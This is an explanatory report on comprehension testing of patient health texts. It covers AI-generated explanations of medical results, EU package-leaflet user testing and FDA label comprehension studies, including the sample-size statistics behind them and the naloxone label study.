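# Comprehension testing of AI-generated health explanations for patients before release

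## What patients read from AI, and how understanding is measured

A comprehension test is a study in which people like a text's intended readers read it and then answer questions that show whether they understood it. Regulators in Europe and the United States already expect such tests for certain materials that patients read on their own, including medicine leaflets, the labels of some over-the-counter drugs, and genetic reports sold directly to consumers. AI explanation tools are a newer source of patient material. They use a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to rewrite scan reports, laboratory results, discharge notes and consent forms in everyday words, or to answer patients' questions about them in conversation. Whether these tools should have to pass a comprehension test before patients rely on them is an open question, and it has become a practical one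 because of how Americans now receive their medical results.

### Results before the doctor calls

Many US patients see their test results in a patient portal, the website or app where a hospital or practice shows them their records. Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026), in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, analyzed responses from the 6,045 adults in a 2024 national survey who had had a medical test in the past year. Seventy percent had looked at results in a portal, and 58 percent had done so before hearing from a clinician. Only 28 percent said that anyone had offered them a choice about it. The survey had a response rate of 27 percent, so these shares are approximate. Among patients whose clinicians had offered them online access, 68.6 percent looked at results before hearing from a clinician, according to Rutgers' *Lindenfeld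 et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026), which draws on the same survey.

*When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that patients see 44 percent of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does. The figure probably comes from a study of 1.19 million examinations from 2021 and 2022, which Solomon (2024) described in *Study reports Cures Act tied to quicker release, access of imaging reports*.

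The 21st Century Cures Act contributed to this by prohibiting "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information. The regulations under it have applied since April 5, 2021. Hospitals do not have to send out every result unprompted, but they must respond without needless delay once a patient asks for access. Under official guidance quoted in Reed Smith's *The Rise and Withdrawal of the Requestor Preferences Exception*, a general policy of holding back lab results until a clinician has reviewed them is a likely violation. Many organizations responded by releasing everything immediately.

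A hospital can honor an individual patient's request to delay the release of a result. In August 2024 the US health department proposed an exception that would have given providers firmer legal protection for following such preferences, then moved to withdraw it in December 2025. Since September 2025, Texas has required that reports likely to show cancer stay out of the portal until the third day after they are final. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, some patients would not have misread their results if a physician had delivered the news. *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* cites a survey of 8,139 people in which 95.7 percent preferred immediate release even if the practitioner had not yet seen the result.

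Patients may read documents that one doctor wrote for another with no one there to explain them, and a chatbot is an obvious place to turn for help. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Its report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), found that 39 percent of chatbot users, or 20 percent of all adults, use chatbots to help understand lab results, and that 34 percent of adults use them for at least one of eight health purposes. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 29 percent of adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent two years before. In an earlier KFF poll, from February and March 2026, 41 percent of those who use AI for health information, or 13 percent of the public, had uploaded personal material such as test results or doctors' notes.

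Hospitals and their suppliers have begun to build AI explanations into patient portals. Epic, which makes the widely used MyChart portal, offers clinicians a drafting tool called Art. When a clinician opens a result, Art drafts a plain-language note to the patient, which the clinician can correct before sending. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital group in Houston, has used Art to send over 55,000 messages. Another Epic tool, Emmie, answers patients without clinician review. Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026) describes how patients type questions about their records into MyChart and get immediate answers based on their own chart. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* reports that the care team could not see these conversations at launch. Oracle (2026), a competitor, put a portal with similar plain-language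 explanations on general sale in the US in August.

About 78 percent of Americans in a Pew survey were open to AI translating medical information for patients, according to *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026). But in the June survey, 80 percent of the adults asked thought a provider should tell them when AI explains their lab results.

### Five ways to judge a patient text

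In an invented example, a radiologist writes, "Indeterminate 6 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe. Recommend follow-up chest CT in 6 to 12 months." An AI explanation tool rewrites this as "The scan found a small spot in your right lung. Most spots like this are not cancer. You should have another scan in 6 to 12 months." Nothing in the AI version is false, but a reader can still believe that the scan has ruled out cancer, or that people who feel fine can skip the follow-up scan.

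Whether that happens depends partly on the reader's health literacy. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the ability to access, understand and apply health information when making decisions about care. Besides reading, it includes numeracy and the listening and communication skills that people need to find their way through a health system. Someone may read every word of the example easily and still have no clear idea what "most" implies for their own lung.

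The cheapest way to judge the text is a readability score, a school-grade estimate that a computer works out from word and sentence length, with no reader involved. The best-known formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The radiologist's version has 2 sentences, 19 words and 34 syllables (reading the numbers and abbreviations aloud), which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9.2. The plain version has 3 sentences, 27 words and 30 syllables, which gives 3.51 + 13.11 − 15.59, or about grade 1.0. That is well within the sixth-grade limit that major US health bodies advise for patient materials. If the word "not" were deleted from the plain version, patients would read that most such spots are cancer, but the grade would improve slightly, to 0.95. Scrambling the words inside each sentence would not change the grade. The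 formula also counts short technical words such as "node" or "stent" as easy.

An expert checklist comes closer to how a reader experiences the text. The usual one is the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A trained rater marks whether each statement on a list applies to the material, such as whether it makes its purpose evident or uses common, everyday language. One group of items yields a percentage for understandability, and a smaller group yields a percentage for actionability, meaning whether a reader can tell what to do next. A rater would give the lung text credit for naming an action. But the rater already knows what a nodule is, and so could easily miss that a patient might read "most spots like this are not cancer" as an all-clear. PEMAT also does not check whether the medical content is right.

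One way to measure understanding is to ask patients to rate their own. In the 2024 survey, 66 percent of those who had read results before hearing from a clinician said they understood them "well" or "very well". The share was 77 percent among people at ease with digital tools and 53 percent among those least at ease. Nobody compared these answers with the results. A patient who took the lung text for an all-clear would have ticked "very well", so the people most in need of correction may be the most confident. Ratings of helpfulness have the same weakness. Ninety-five percent of Americans who use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful, but this does not show that they understand it.

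A comprehension test measures tested understanding, which is how well readers answer questions about the content. For the lung text, "Which lung is the spot in?" would be a poor question because nearly everyone would get it right. A better one is "Does this scan show that the spot is not cancer?" The right answer is no, because this scan cannot tell, and the second scan is needed to see whether the spot grows. Another good question is "Eight months from now you feel well. Do you still need the scan?" Both better questions test key messages, the points a reader must grasp to act safely. Researchers have run such tests on AI texts. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, participants answered 82.2 percent of questions correctly after reading reports simplified by ChatGPT, compared with 62.2 percent after reading the originals. Test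 results can mislead if the questions are too easy, or if volunteers answer calmly about an imaginary nodule when real patients would be reading about one they have just found in their own report.

The measure closest to what matters is what patients do after reading an explanation, such as whether they go back for a scan. This is slow to collect and hard to interpret, because patients may keep an appointment because of a reminder or miss it because of the cost, whatever they understood. At Memorial Hermann, patients sent 32 percent fewer follow-up messages about test results when the clinician had started from Art's draft. The notes may have answered their questions, or they may have reassured some patients who ought to have asked. Clinicians may also have used the drafts more often for simple results, which raise fewer questions. Asking a sample of the recipients a few questions could help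 separate these explanations, which a count of messages cannot do.

### Correct but misread, clear but wrong

Patients can misunderstand accurate health information, as some do with genetic test results. Laboratories sometimes report a "variant of uncertain significance", a change in a gene that they cannot yet class as harmful or harmless. In *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release*, a study from October 2026, 7 of the 17 participants with such a result said that it was negative, although the laboratory had made no error. Hearing the result from a genetic counselor did not clearly help. Across all result types, 90 percent of patients who heard from a counselor named their result correctly, compared with 92 percent of those who got it straight from the portal. The numbers are small, and doctors usually do not change a patient's care because of an uncertain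 variant, so the mistake may do little harm at first. It does more harm if the laboratory later reclassifies the variant and the patient has stopped paying attention.

In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite failure, clear text that is wrong, when they trained language models to write more simply. They collected 533 common health questions and scored 25 models' answers on Flesch-Kincaid grade and the share of medical terms. To measure accuracy, they had another language model respond to a multiple-choice question using each answer as its source. Training that rewarded models for writing near a sixth-grade level and avoiding medical terms greatly improved the readability scores, but it often lowered accuracy because the answers left out content that the questions asked about. Because a language model took the test, the experiment does not show how much a person would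 have learned from the answers.

That gap is common in research on AI health texts. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, both since surpassed by newer models, deliver diagnoses to imaginary patients of different ages, origins and levels of education. They measured what they call understandability with five readability formulas, which put most of the output at roughly grades 9 to 13. They concede that such scores are only a proxy for comprehension. Claude's text did drop to about grade 6.8 for patients with a high school education or less, but this describes the model's style and doesn't show that such patients would have understood the diagnosis.

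Kafle and colleagues (2026) criticize evaluations in this field for relying largely on automated readability metrics, but their own evaluation adds only user ratings. Their system, MediClear, answers questions about diabetes. It computes the reading grade level of each draft and rewrites it up to three times, until the grade is 6 or lower. On 30 test questions, the average grade fell from 7.1 to 4.3, and 29 answers met the target. Software that keeps rewriting until it reaches a score will usually reach it, so the score then gives little information about the text. Ten people also rated the answers for ease, trustworthiness and satisfaction, and 45 of 49 responses expressed willingness to use the system again. The researchers did not test the raters' understanding with questions about diabetes. Readability formulas are appealing because they are free, run instantly and can steer a model during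 training, whereas readers must be recruited and paid.

A rule requiring tested understanding would have to specify who does the testing, what they test and when. For a chatbot that patients use at home, the only candidate with control over the product is the company that makes it. For a tool inside a patient portal, the tester could be the software company or the hospital that switches the tool on, and either could hire an outside tester. A leaflet is one text that every patient reads, but an AI explanation tool writes a different text for each patient, so testers would have to sample its output or watch people converse with it. No one can assemble a panel of readers in the minutes between a lab result and its appearance in a portal, and clinician review is the only human check available at that point. A panel is feasible before a tool's launch and again before a new model replaces the one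 inside it. The question is whether regulators should require the tool's maker, or the hospital that adopts it, to show before launch and before each major change that a preset share of readers similar to the intended patients can correctly answer questions about the key messages in explanations the tool actually produced.

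## European medicine leaflets: testing with small groups of readers

Almost every medicine sold in the European Union has a printed leaflet in the box. Since late 2005, a company that wants to sell a new medicine there has had to show that it consulted patients about the leaflet. Companies usually do this by giving a draft to small groups of readers, asking them questions about it, and rewriting the parts they get wrong.

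### A duty to consult patients

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the main EU law on medicines for people, requires companies to consult patients about their leaflets. Under Article 59(3), as amended in 2004, a leaflet must "reflect the results of consultations with target patient groups" so that it is legible, clear and easy to use. Another article requires the company to send those results to the regulator with its application. The requirements cover every approval granted after October 30, 2005, for both prescription and nonprescription medicines.

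Legislators did not specify how companies should consult patients. The European Commission's *Guideline on the readability of the labelling and package leaflet* (2009) gives detailed advice on this, as well as on writing and layout. It recommends type of at least 9 points, short sentences, and, where possible, lists of no more than five or six items. It also recommends putting instructions before the reasons for them, and listing common side effects first unless a rarer, more serious one calls for urgent action.

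Companies also work from a template of standard headings and phrases that European regulators have agreed on. The Commission does not accept the template as a substitute for consulting patients, and early evidence supports this position. Researchers gave 20 consumers a leaflet based on the Commission's 1997 model, and gave a matched group of 20 a leaflet based on good information design. They wanted at least 16 of the 20 to answer each of 15 questions correctly. The leaflet based on the Commission's model met that target on three questions, and the other leaflet met it on eight.

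Almost all companies run a user test, though they may choose another method if they can justify it, according to *Performance-based readability testing of participant information for a Phase 3 IVF trial*. Australian leaflet writers had used user tests since the 1990s.

### A user test from pilot to final round

Sherwood, an assessor at the Swedish medicines agency, uses a leaflet for sore-throat tablets as an example in the slide presentation *User test*. According to the leaflet, patients should take the tablets with a light meal and avoid alcohol, which can worsen the tiredness the tablets often cause. They should take special care if the sore throat has lasted more than five days.

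The company starts by listing its key messages and writing about 15 questions on them, each with an expected answer. The questions should use different words from the leaflet, so that readers cannot answer by matching phrases. For the alcohol advice, an interviewer might ask, "Friends invite you out for a beer while you are taking these tablets. What should you do, and why?" Sherwood warns against questions that people can answer with yes, no or "talk to my doctor", because they can give those answers without understanding the text. Asking for a reason makes that harder. By this standard, the lung nodule question, "Do you still need the scan?", should also ask why. Sherwood also advises companies to anticipate unexpected answers. For example, some readers asked what to do if they are allergic to an ingredient might describe how to treat a rash, when the expected answer is not to take the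 tablets.

The company then recruits people who could plausibly need the medicine, leaving out doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The Commission advises including people who do not use written documents at work and people who find reading difficult, reasoning that a text they can use will work for everyone. Two or three people take part in a pilot to check whether the questions work, though less experienced testers may need up to six participants.

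In the main test, an interviewer sees one reader at a time for up to 45 minutes. The reader gets a full-color mock-up on the paper the company will use, since small type or a bad fold can make even well-worded text hard to use. The interviewer asks the questions aloud, in a different order from the leaflet's. For each question, the reader has to find the relevant passage, explain it in their own words and say what they would do. The interviewer also notes where readers have trouble.

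Suppose four of the first ten readers miss the alcohol advice because it sits in the middle of a paragraph about food. The company could give alcohol its own subheading and try the new version on ten new people. It repeats this until a round of ten produces satisfactory results, then tests the same version on another ten. At least 20 people have then read the final text, none of whom saw an earlier draft. The company sends the regulator the questions, answers, interviewers' notes and every version of the leaflet.

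### What 81 percent means

For each question, 90 percent of readers must find the information, and 90 percent of those who find it must show that they understand it. Together, these targets require 81 percent of all readers (0.9 × 0.9) to find and understand the information. With 20 readers that comes to 16.2 people, and the Commission accepts 16, or 80 percent. The target applies to each question separately, so a high score on storage cannot make up for a low score on overdoses.

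The 16 of 20 readers who answer a question correctly do not have to be the same people for every question. In a test with 15 questions and exactly 16 correct answers to each, readers give 60 wrong answers in total. The leaflet can therefore pass when every reader gets three questions wrong and nobody has understood all of it, or when four readers, a fifth of the group, get every question wrong and have understood none of it. Twenty people are also too few for a reliable estimate of how many patients would understand the leaflet.

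### Testing part of a leaflet, or relying on an earlier test

A full test covers the whole leaflet, including its layout. Regulators always expect a new consultation for medicines with a new active substance, a new presentation or particular critical safety issues. They also expect one when a medicine's legal status changes, for instance from prescription to over-the-counter sale.

In other cases a company can use bridging, which means relying on the test of a similar leaflet. Bridging is easiest to justify when a generic medicine has the same leaflet text as a product whose leaflet has passed testing. If the generic company has also tested its own page design on another product, it can bridge to two tests, one for the words and one for the layout. Sherwood is skeptical of bridging to three or more, because sections that worked in separate leaflets still have to fit together. He suggests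 that a new test is sometimes easier.

A focus test covers only part of a leaflet. For example, a company might interview readers about the instructions for a new injection device and rely on an earlier test of a similar leaflet for the rest, which is called bridging.

Companies also give weaker reasons for not testing, and Sherwood answers several of them. A medicine that has been on the market for years may have drawn no complaints because its leaflet is so bad that nobody reads it. Even if the doctor has explained everything, the patient can forget, or side effects can appear weeks later.

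Companies normally need to test a leaflet in only one language. For medicines approved through EU-wide procedures, regulators agree on the English text during the scientific assessment, and the company is then responsible for translating it faithfully. A German or Greek patient may therefore get a leaflet that no one has tested in their language.

### Forty readers and a cancer medicine

Raynor and Bryant (2013), in *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public*, used this method on a similar kind of document, the summary in which the European Medicines Agency, the EU's medicines regulator, explains to the public why it approved a medicine. A patient reviews each summary for plain language before publication, but the Agency does not test the summaries on ordinary readers. Raynor and Bryant tested the summary for Bondronat, which is used for high blood calcium caused by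 cancer and for breast cancer that has spread to the bones.

Two pharmacists picked out 19 key points, and interviewers questioned 40 people from the Leeds area of England in four rounds of ten, with no one taking part twice. The rounds tested the original leaflet on paper, a revised paper version, the original on screen and a revised screen version. Each round had two university graduates and four people who had left education by 16, and seven of the ten did not regularly use written documents at work.

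On paper, only 6 of the original's 19 points met the 90/90 target. All ten readers found the passage saying that the tablets can irritate the food pipe, but none could explain it adequately. Nobody could explain the document's purpose either, which was stated in an italicized box at the top. One reader said people would skip such a box as "the boring bit". Yet most of the ten said they had no problem with the language. If the researchers had measured only self-rated understanding, they might have left the text unchanged.

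Raynor rewrote the summary to address these failures. The new version put the purpose under the heading "Who is this report for" instead of in a box, and added numbered sections and a short table of contents because readers had struggled to navigate the original. It replaced "hypercalcaemia" with "high calcium levels" and turned a dense paragraph of side effects into a bulleted list. It also gave the frequency of an inflamed food pipe as "less than 1 in 10 people" instead of "between 1 and 10 patients in a hundred", and the number of correct answers rose from five to nine. However, the new phrase has no lower limit, so it would also fit a side effect that affects one person in a million.

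Fourteen points met the target in the revised paper version. The number that met it on screen rose from 6 to 16. The table below shows, for some of the points, how many of the ten readers in each round found and understood them.

| Question | Paper, original | Paper, revised | Screen, original | Screen, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the tablets do to the food pipe? | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
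| What is the purpose of this report? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| When is Bondronat used in breast cancer? | 4 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| How many people given an infusion got a fever? | 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| How does Bondronat prevent broken bones? | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Which group of patients got a new bone problem first? | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

In both formats, fewer readers correctly answered the question about preventing broken bones after the revision. A difference of two or three people in ten may be chance, but rewriting can also damage a passage that worked before, so the final version is worth testing again. Half the on-screen readers still could not say which group of patients got a new bone problem first, which is one of the study results that show whether the medicine works. Raynor and Bryant revised each format only once, but a company with a leaflet in this state would have to keep revising and testing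 it.

The study also shows that a revised leaflet can fail the target on a point even when as many readers answer correctly as before. Eight of ten readers of the original paper version correctly named the people who cannot take the tablets, as did eight of ten readers of the revised version. The original passed on this point because only nine readers had found the passage, so eight was a large enough share of those who found it. The revision failed because all ten had found it. The simpler 16-in-20 rule would require eight correct answers from ten readers. By that count, the revision raised the number of points passed from 7 to 17 on paper and from 8 to 16 on screen.

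The study tested a single document, and the researchers had an interest in the method. Raynor co-founded Luto Research, which conducted the interviews, and Bryant was its general manager. Each round also used different participants, although the researchers matched the groups by age, sex and education. Still, chance or bias is unlikely to account for the rise from zero correct answers to ten in both formats. Ten ordinary readers could not explain the central safety warning in a text that reviewers, including a patient, had approved.

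### Have leaflets become easier to understand?

Companies now test their leaflets, and in the UK alone they had tested several thousand within a few years of the rule's introduction. It is much harder to establish whether patients understand leaflets better as a result. A good study would test leaflets for the same medicines from before and after 2005 on comparable readers. *Readability Analysis of the Package Leaflets for Biological Medicines* takes a simpler approach, using readability formulas to compare the 2007 and 2013 leaflets of 36 medicines, and acknowledges the lack of a test with patients as a limitation.

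The Commission also paid for a study of the leaflets' shortcomings and reported on it to the Parliament in 2017, more than a decade after the rule took effect. The study found that the language was still often too complex and the layout not always user-friendly, and that older people and people with low literacy were at a particular disadvantage.

Part of the explanation is that testers control only some of the text. AESGP, EFPIA and MfE's *Patient information on medicinal products* (2024), a paper by three industry associations, notes that legislation fixes the leaflet's sections and their order, and that the content must be fully consistent with the technical summary for health professionals. If readers get lost among the side effects, a company can regroup and reword them but cannot drop most of them. EFPIA (2025), which represents research-based drug companies, has asked regulators to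 revise the template again to make leaflets shorter. Shorter leaflets would also help manufacturers fit several languages into one box, so the request is not purely about patients.

Participants in a user test have agreed to read the leaflet, and the interviewer's questions signal that there is something to find. At home, people may never unfold it. A company can learn from the test whether someone who looks for the alcohol warning can find and use it, but little about how many patients will look.

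Pelizzari (2024), in *The Challenges for EU User Testing Policies for Patient Information Leaflets*, reviewed the literature and regulatory documents and concluded that samples often lack diversity, that tests may be biased when drug companies run them on their own leaflets, and that there are no testing protocols for translated leaflets. The Commission's advice on recruiting weak readers sets no minimum number. If four of the 20 participants are weak readers, the leaflet can meet the target of 16 even if all four fail.

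The concern about independence is harder to settle because the company chooses the key messages and has a medicine waiting for approval, whether it runs the test itself or hires a contractor. The Commission forbids easy or trivial questions written to guarantee success, and assessors can check for them because they receive the questionnaire and the answers. They will find it harder to notice that an interviewer gave generous hints.

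Defenders of the method see it as a way to find faults, which a writer then has to fix. The Commission notes that "Testing itself does not improve the quality of the information". On this view, a sample of ten is enough, because if four of ten readers stumble over the same sentence, a company does not need to interview 400 more people before rewriting it. It also matters less whether the testers are independent. The Commission even recommends that the leaflet's writer sit in on some of the interviews to learn from watching readers get lost.

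This is a good defense of the early rounds, but it works less well for the final one, where the company has to meet a numerical target and approval can depend on the result. The company then has a reason to prefer easy questions and cooperative readers, and the regulator is treating a tool for improving drafts as evidence that the finished leaflet is good enough. An outside tester and a fixed quota of weak readers would help most in that round, and would leave the writer free to learn from the earlier ones.

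### The 2026 reform

On November 25, 2026, the European Parliament approved a reform of EU medicines law that keeps the duty to consult patients (Euronews, *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?*, 2026). Article 64(3) in the compromise text of the new directive, which the Council of the EU (2026) published in March, repeats the old sentence on consultation word for word. Companies must still submit the results, and authorities must refuse approval if the leaflet does not comply with the chapter that contains this duty. The law firm Bird & Bird considered substantive changes to the compromise text unlikely.

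According to the European Patients' Forum (2024), the Parliament's earlier position included a key information section in the leaflet that would reflect consultations with patient organizations. Article 64 of the compromise text has no such provision, though it leaves the detailed list of contents to an annex.

The compromise text also does not prescribe a method or a target for the consultation, so the details will continue to depend on guidance. National regulators still work from the 2009 guideline. The current *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* from HALMED, the Croatian agency, cite it alongside a national law amended in 2025.

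In a larger change, Article 63 requires companies to supply the leaflet both on paper in the box and electronically. After consulting patients and health professionals, a member state can allow only one format, for some or all medicines. If it chooses electronic only, patients can still ask for a free printed copy. According to *Better shortage prevention and timelier access to medicines*, a summary of the deal by the consumer organization BEUC, the Commission will not be able to abolish paper leaflets across the EU.

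Drug companies had pushed for the move away from paper. EFPIA argues that electronic leaflets let people search the text and enlarge the type, and could eventually offer personalized content. BEUC (2025) objected that some patients can get safety information only on paper. One participant in the Bondronat study similarly told the interviewer that a screen version would be of little use to someone without a computer.

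Article 64 does not require separate consultations for the paper and electronic versions. The Bondronat results suggest that a pass in one format does not guarantee a pass in the other. Among readers of the original summary, three of ten understood the figure for fever on paper, compared with nine of ten on screen. The groups were small, but a company that tests only on paper could miss a fault that appears on a phone.

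Personalized leaflets would be a bigger problem for a method designed to test one fixed text. The new directive may delay them. Technology that gives access to the electronic leaflet must not allow anyone to identify, profile or track its users, so a company would have little information for tailoring the text.

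## US nonprescription drug labels: testing against a preset target

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require companies to run comprehension tests on nonprescription drug labels. In a European user test, a leaflet can pass if 16 of 20 readers answer correctly. The FDA wants much stronger statistical evidence that a label has reached its target, so a company usually needs several hundred readers.

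### Why FDA can require a study

Someone who buys a painkiller in a supermarket may not speak to a doctor or pharmacist before taking it. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug needs a prescription if people cannot use it safely without a licensed practitioner's supervision. The Act also treats a drug as misbranded unless the required information on its label is "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual". FDA's regulations extend this standard to people of low comprehension.

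These provisions do not mention reader studies, but FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) bases the agency's authority to require them on these provisions and on the Act's demand for adequate tests of whether a drug is safe when people use it as the label directs. If buyers have only the label to go by, a company can hardly show that they will use the drug safely without showing that they understand the label. The agency restated its position in *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs; Request for Information* (2025), adding that it typically wants more data when there is less evidence on how people use a drug without a practitioner.

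FDA may require a label study:

- before it approves a new drug for nonprescription sale
- when a company proposes a new use, a new group of users or a new strength
- when a company proposes a substantive label change, such as different directions or a new warning
- when a company wants to sell a new active ingredient under a brand name that people associate with other ingredients
- when buyers also need a leaflet inside the package

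Testing substantive changes is sensible because new wording can make a text worse, as it did for one point in the Bondronat summary.

Companies have limited freedom over label design because, since 1999, FDA has required a standard "Drug Facts" panel with fixed headings in a fixed order, from active ingredients through uses and warnings to directions. FDA's *OTC labeling questions and answers* explains why the minimum type size is 6 points, compared with the 9 points that the European Commission recommends for leaflets. One study that FDA reviewed put the threshold for readers over 60 at 6.7 points, but the text also has to fit on small packages. A company that wants to depart from the standard panel should test its own version against the standard one.

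### Key messages and the questions that test them

In practice, companies start from FDA's 2010 guidance when designing a study, although it is not binding and they can use another method that satisfies the law. The company first chooses its key messages, which FDA calls communication objectives. Primary messages are those that could seriously harm the buyer if misunderstood, such as the dose, a dangerous drug interaction or when to stop taking the drug. Before the study, the company sets a target comprehension level for each primary message based on the medical consequences of a mistake. Secondary messages, such as advice to keep eating a healthy diet, do not need a target. The company does not have to test everything on the label, so its choice of primary messages largely determines how hard the test will be.

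FDA wants questions that make readers apply the information on the label. In one of its examples, readers have to work out from the label how many teaspoons of the drug Jennifer should give her son, who is 8 years old and weighs 52 pounds. This kind of question can catch readers who can read the dosing table aloud but choose the wrong row.

Other questions describe a person and ask for a decision, such as whether it is okay for Sally, who is pregnant, to take the drug. These questions have only two possible answers, so readers who guess will be right half the time. If 80 percent of readers understand the warning and the rest guess, about 90 percent will answer correctly, and the label will seem to meet a 90 percent target. FDA therefore advises interviewers to follow up with "Why did you say that?" and to take the explanation into account.

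FDA shares Sherwood's concern about "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer. Readers who don't know the correct answer may choose it because it sounds responsible, which FDA calls social desirability. FDA prefers an open question when "talk to a doctor" is the correct answer. It also recommends including "I don't know" in every list of answers, so that readers feel free to admit they don't know.

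The wording of a question can give away the answer. FDA contrasts two questions about Joe, who gets a rash while taking a drug. Asking whether it was okay for Joe to stop the drug and see his doctor suggests the answer, but asking what Joe should do does not. An early question must not teach readers something they need for a later one. Interviewers should write down wrong answers word for word, because knowing why readers went wrong helps a company fix the label.

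### Finding readers with low literacy

FDA wants a broad sample that includes people with no interest in the drug, with few criteria for excluding anyone who can read and understand English. The sample should include people with low literacy in proportion to their share of the US adult population, and the study should be large enough to analyze their results separately.

FDA asks companies to give each participant a short literacy test and does not accept education as a substitute, whereas European testers often identify weak readers by their education or by whether they use documents at work. Results from FDA's own study of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, support this policy. Of the 185 adults who scored as low-literacy readers, 134 had finished high school. Of the 93 adults who had not finished high school, 42 scored in the normal range.

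For the naloxone study, FDA used the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine, in which people read a list of medical words aloud. The test takes a few minutes, but someone who can pronounce a word may not know what it means. For labels that involve numbers, such as doses based on a child's weight, FDA suggests a different test that also covers numeracy.

### How many readers a company needs

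Any sample will give a slightly different result from the whole population. If 93 percent of a sample understand a warning, the true rate among all potential buyers might be 91 or 95 percent. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 studies. Under FDA's rule, a label succeeds on a message only if the lower limit of that interval is above the target. The usual approximation for the lower limit is:

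lower limit = p − 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of readers who answered correctly and n is the number of readers. Suppose the target is 90 percent and 93 percent answer correctly. With 200 readers, the lower limit is 89.5 percent and the label fails. With 280 readers, it is just over 90 percent and the label passes. The approximation slightly overstates the lower limit at such high rates. A stricter "exact" method, which FDA used for naloxone, would require about 390 readers for the label to pass with 93 percent correct.

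The company does not know in advance what share of its sample will answer correctly, so it also has to allow for bad luck. If the true rate is 93 percent and the company recruits 280 readers, it will fail about half the time, simply because about half of all such samples will score below 93 percent. FDA expects companies to plan for at least an 80 percent chance of passing, known as 80 percent power. For a target T and an assumed true rate P, the usual estimate of the sample size is:

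n = [(1.96 × √(T × (1 − T)) + 0.84 × √(P × (1 − P))) ÷ (P − T)]²

With a target of 90 percent and a true rate of 94 percent, the company needs [(0.588 + 0.199) ÷ 0.04]², or about 390 readers. It needs about 720 if the true rate is 93 percent, and about 160 if it is 96 percent. Improving a label before the main study can therefore be cheaper than recruiting enough people to show that a weaker one meets the target. FDA recommends interviews and a pilot study first, and small rounds of readers, as in Europe, are useful at that stage.

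Twenty readers provide very little evidence by this standard. If 16 of 20 answer correctly, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56 to 94 percent. If all 20 answer correctly, the lower limit is still only 83 percent. To clear a 90 percent target, a company would need at least 36 readers, even if all of them answered correctly.

Most studies have several primary messages, and the label normally has to pass on all of them. If a label had an 80 percent chance of passing on each of eight messages and the results were independent, its chance of passing on all eight would be 17 percent. The real chance is higher because people who misunderstand one message tend to misunderstand others, but a company with many key messages still needs either a larger sample or a very clear label.

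### The naloxone label

Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses. US deaths from opioid overdose doubled from 21,089 in 2010 to 42,249 in 2016, and FDA wanted people to be able to buy the drug without a prescription. Manufacturers said that the cost and effort of consumer studies discouraged them from applying. FDA therefore wrote a model label and designed the study to test it, which it had never done before. It hired RTI International and Concentrics Research to run the study.

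The naloxone label has five illustrated steps: check whether the person has overdosed, give a dose, call 911 immediately, keep watching and give more doses if needed, and stay until help arrives. *FDA labeling study helps clear path for OTC naloxone* (Oakes, 2020) reports that researchers interviewed 36 people and revised the wording and pictures several times, then tried out the questions on another 36.

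The main study, FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study*, had 710 participants, of whom 430 were opioid users or their friends and relatives, 140 were teenagers aged 15 to 17, and 140 were adults from the general public. FDA wanted about 30 percent of the sample to have low literacy, and 237 people did. After reading the label alone, participants imagined using the product on a friend and described aloud what they would do. The interviewer then described overdose scenarios and asked what should happen next and why.

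FDA set the highest target, 90 percent, for the message to call 911 immediately. The table shows the share of readers who gave a correct or acceptable answer on each of the eight primary messages, with the lower limit of the confidence interval for the whole sample.

| Key message | Target (%) | All readers (%) | Lower limit (%) | Normal literacy (%) | Low literacy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
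| Check for an overdose | 85 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 97.9 | 91.6 |
| Give a dose | 85 | 98.2 | 96.9 | 99.8 | 94.9 |
| Call 911 immediately | 90 | 90.3 | 87.9 | 94.7 | 81.4 |
| All three steps above | 85 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 87.9 | 67.5 |
| Repeat the dose if needed | 85 | 93.8 | 91.8 | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Stay until help arrives | 85 | 91.1 | 88.8 | 95.1 | 83.1 |
| The drug is for opioid overdose | 80 | 96.5 | 94.9 | 98.1 | 93.2 |
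| Signs of an overdose | 80 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 98.1 | 87.3 |

The label met six of the eight targets. It missed the target for calling 911 because, although 90.3 percent of readers got that step right, the lower limit was below 90. It missed the target for the first three steps together mainly for the same reason. Of the 69 people who got the 911 step wrong, 25 never mentioned calling. The other 44 would have called only under some condition, such as the person not waking up. This mistake can be fatal, because naloxone wears off sooner than most opioids and someone who wakes up can stop breathing again.

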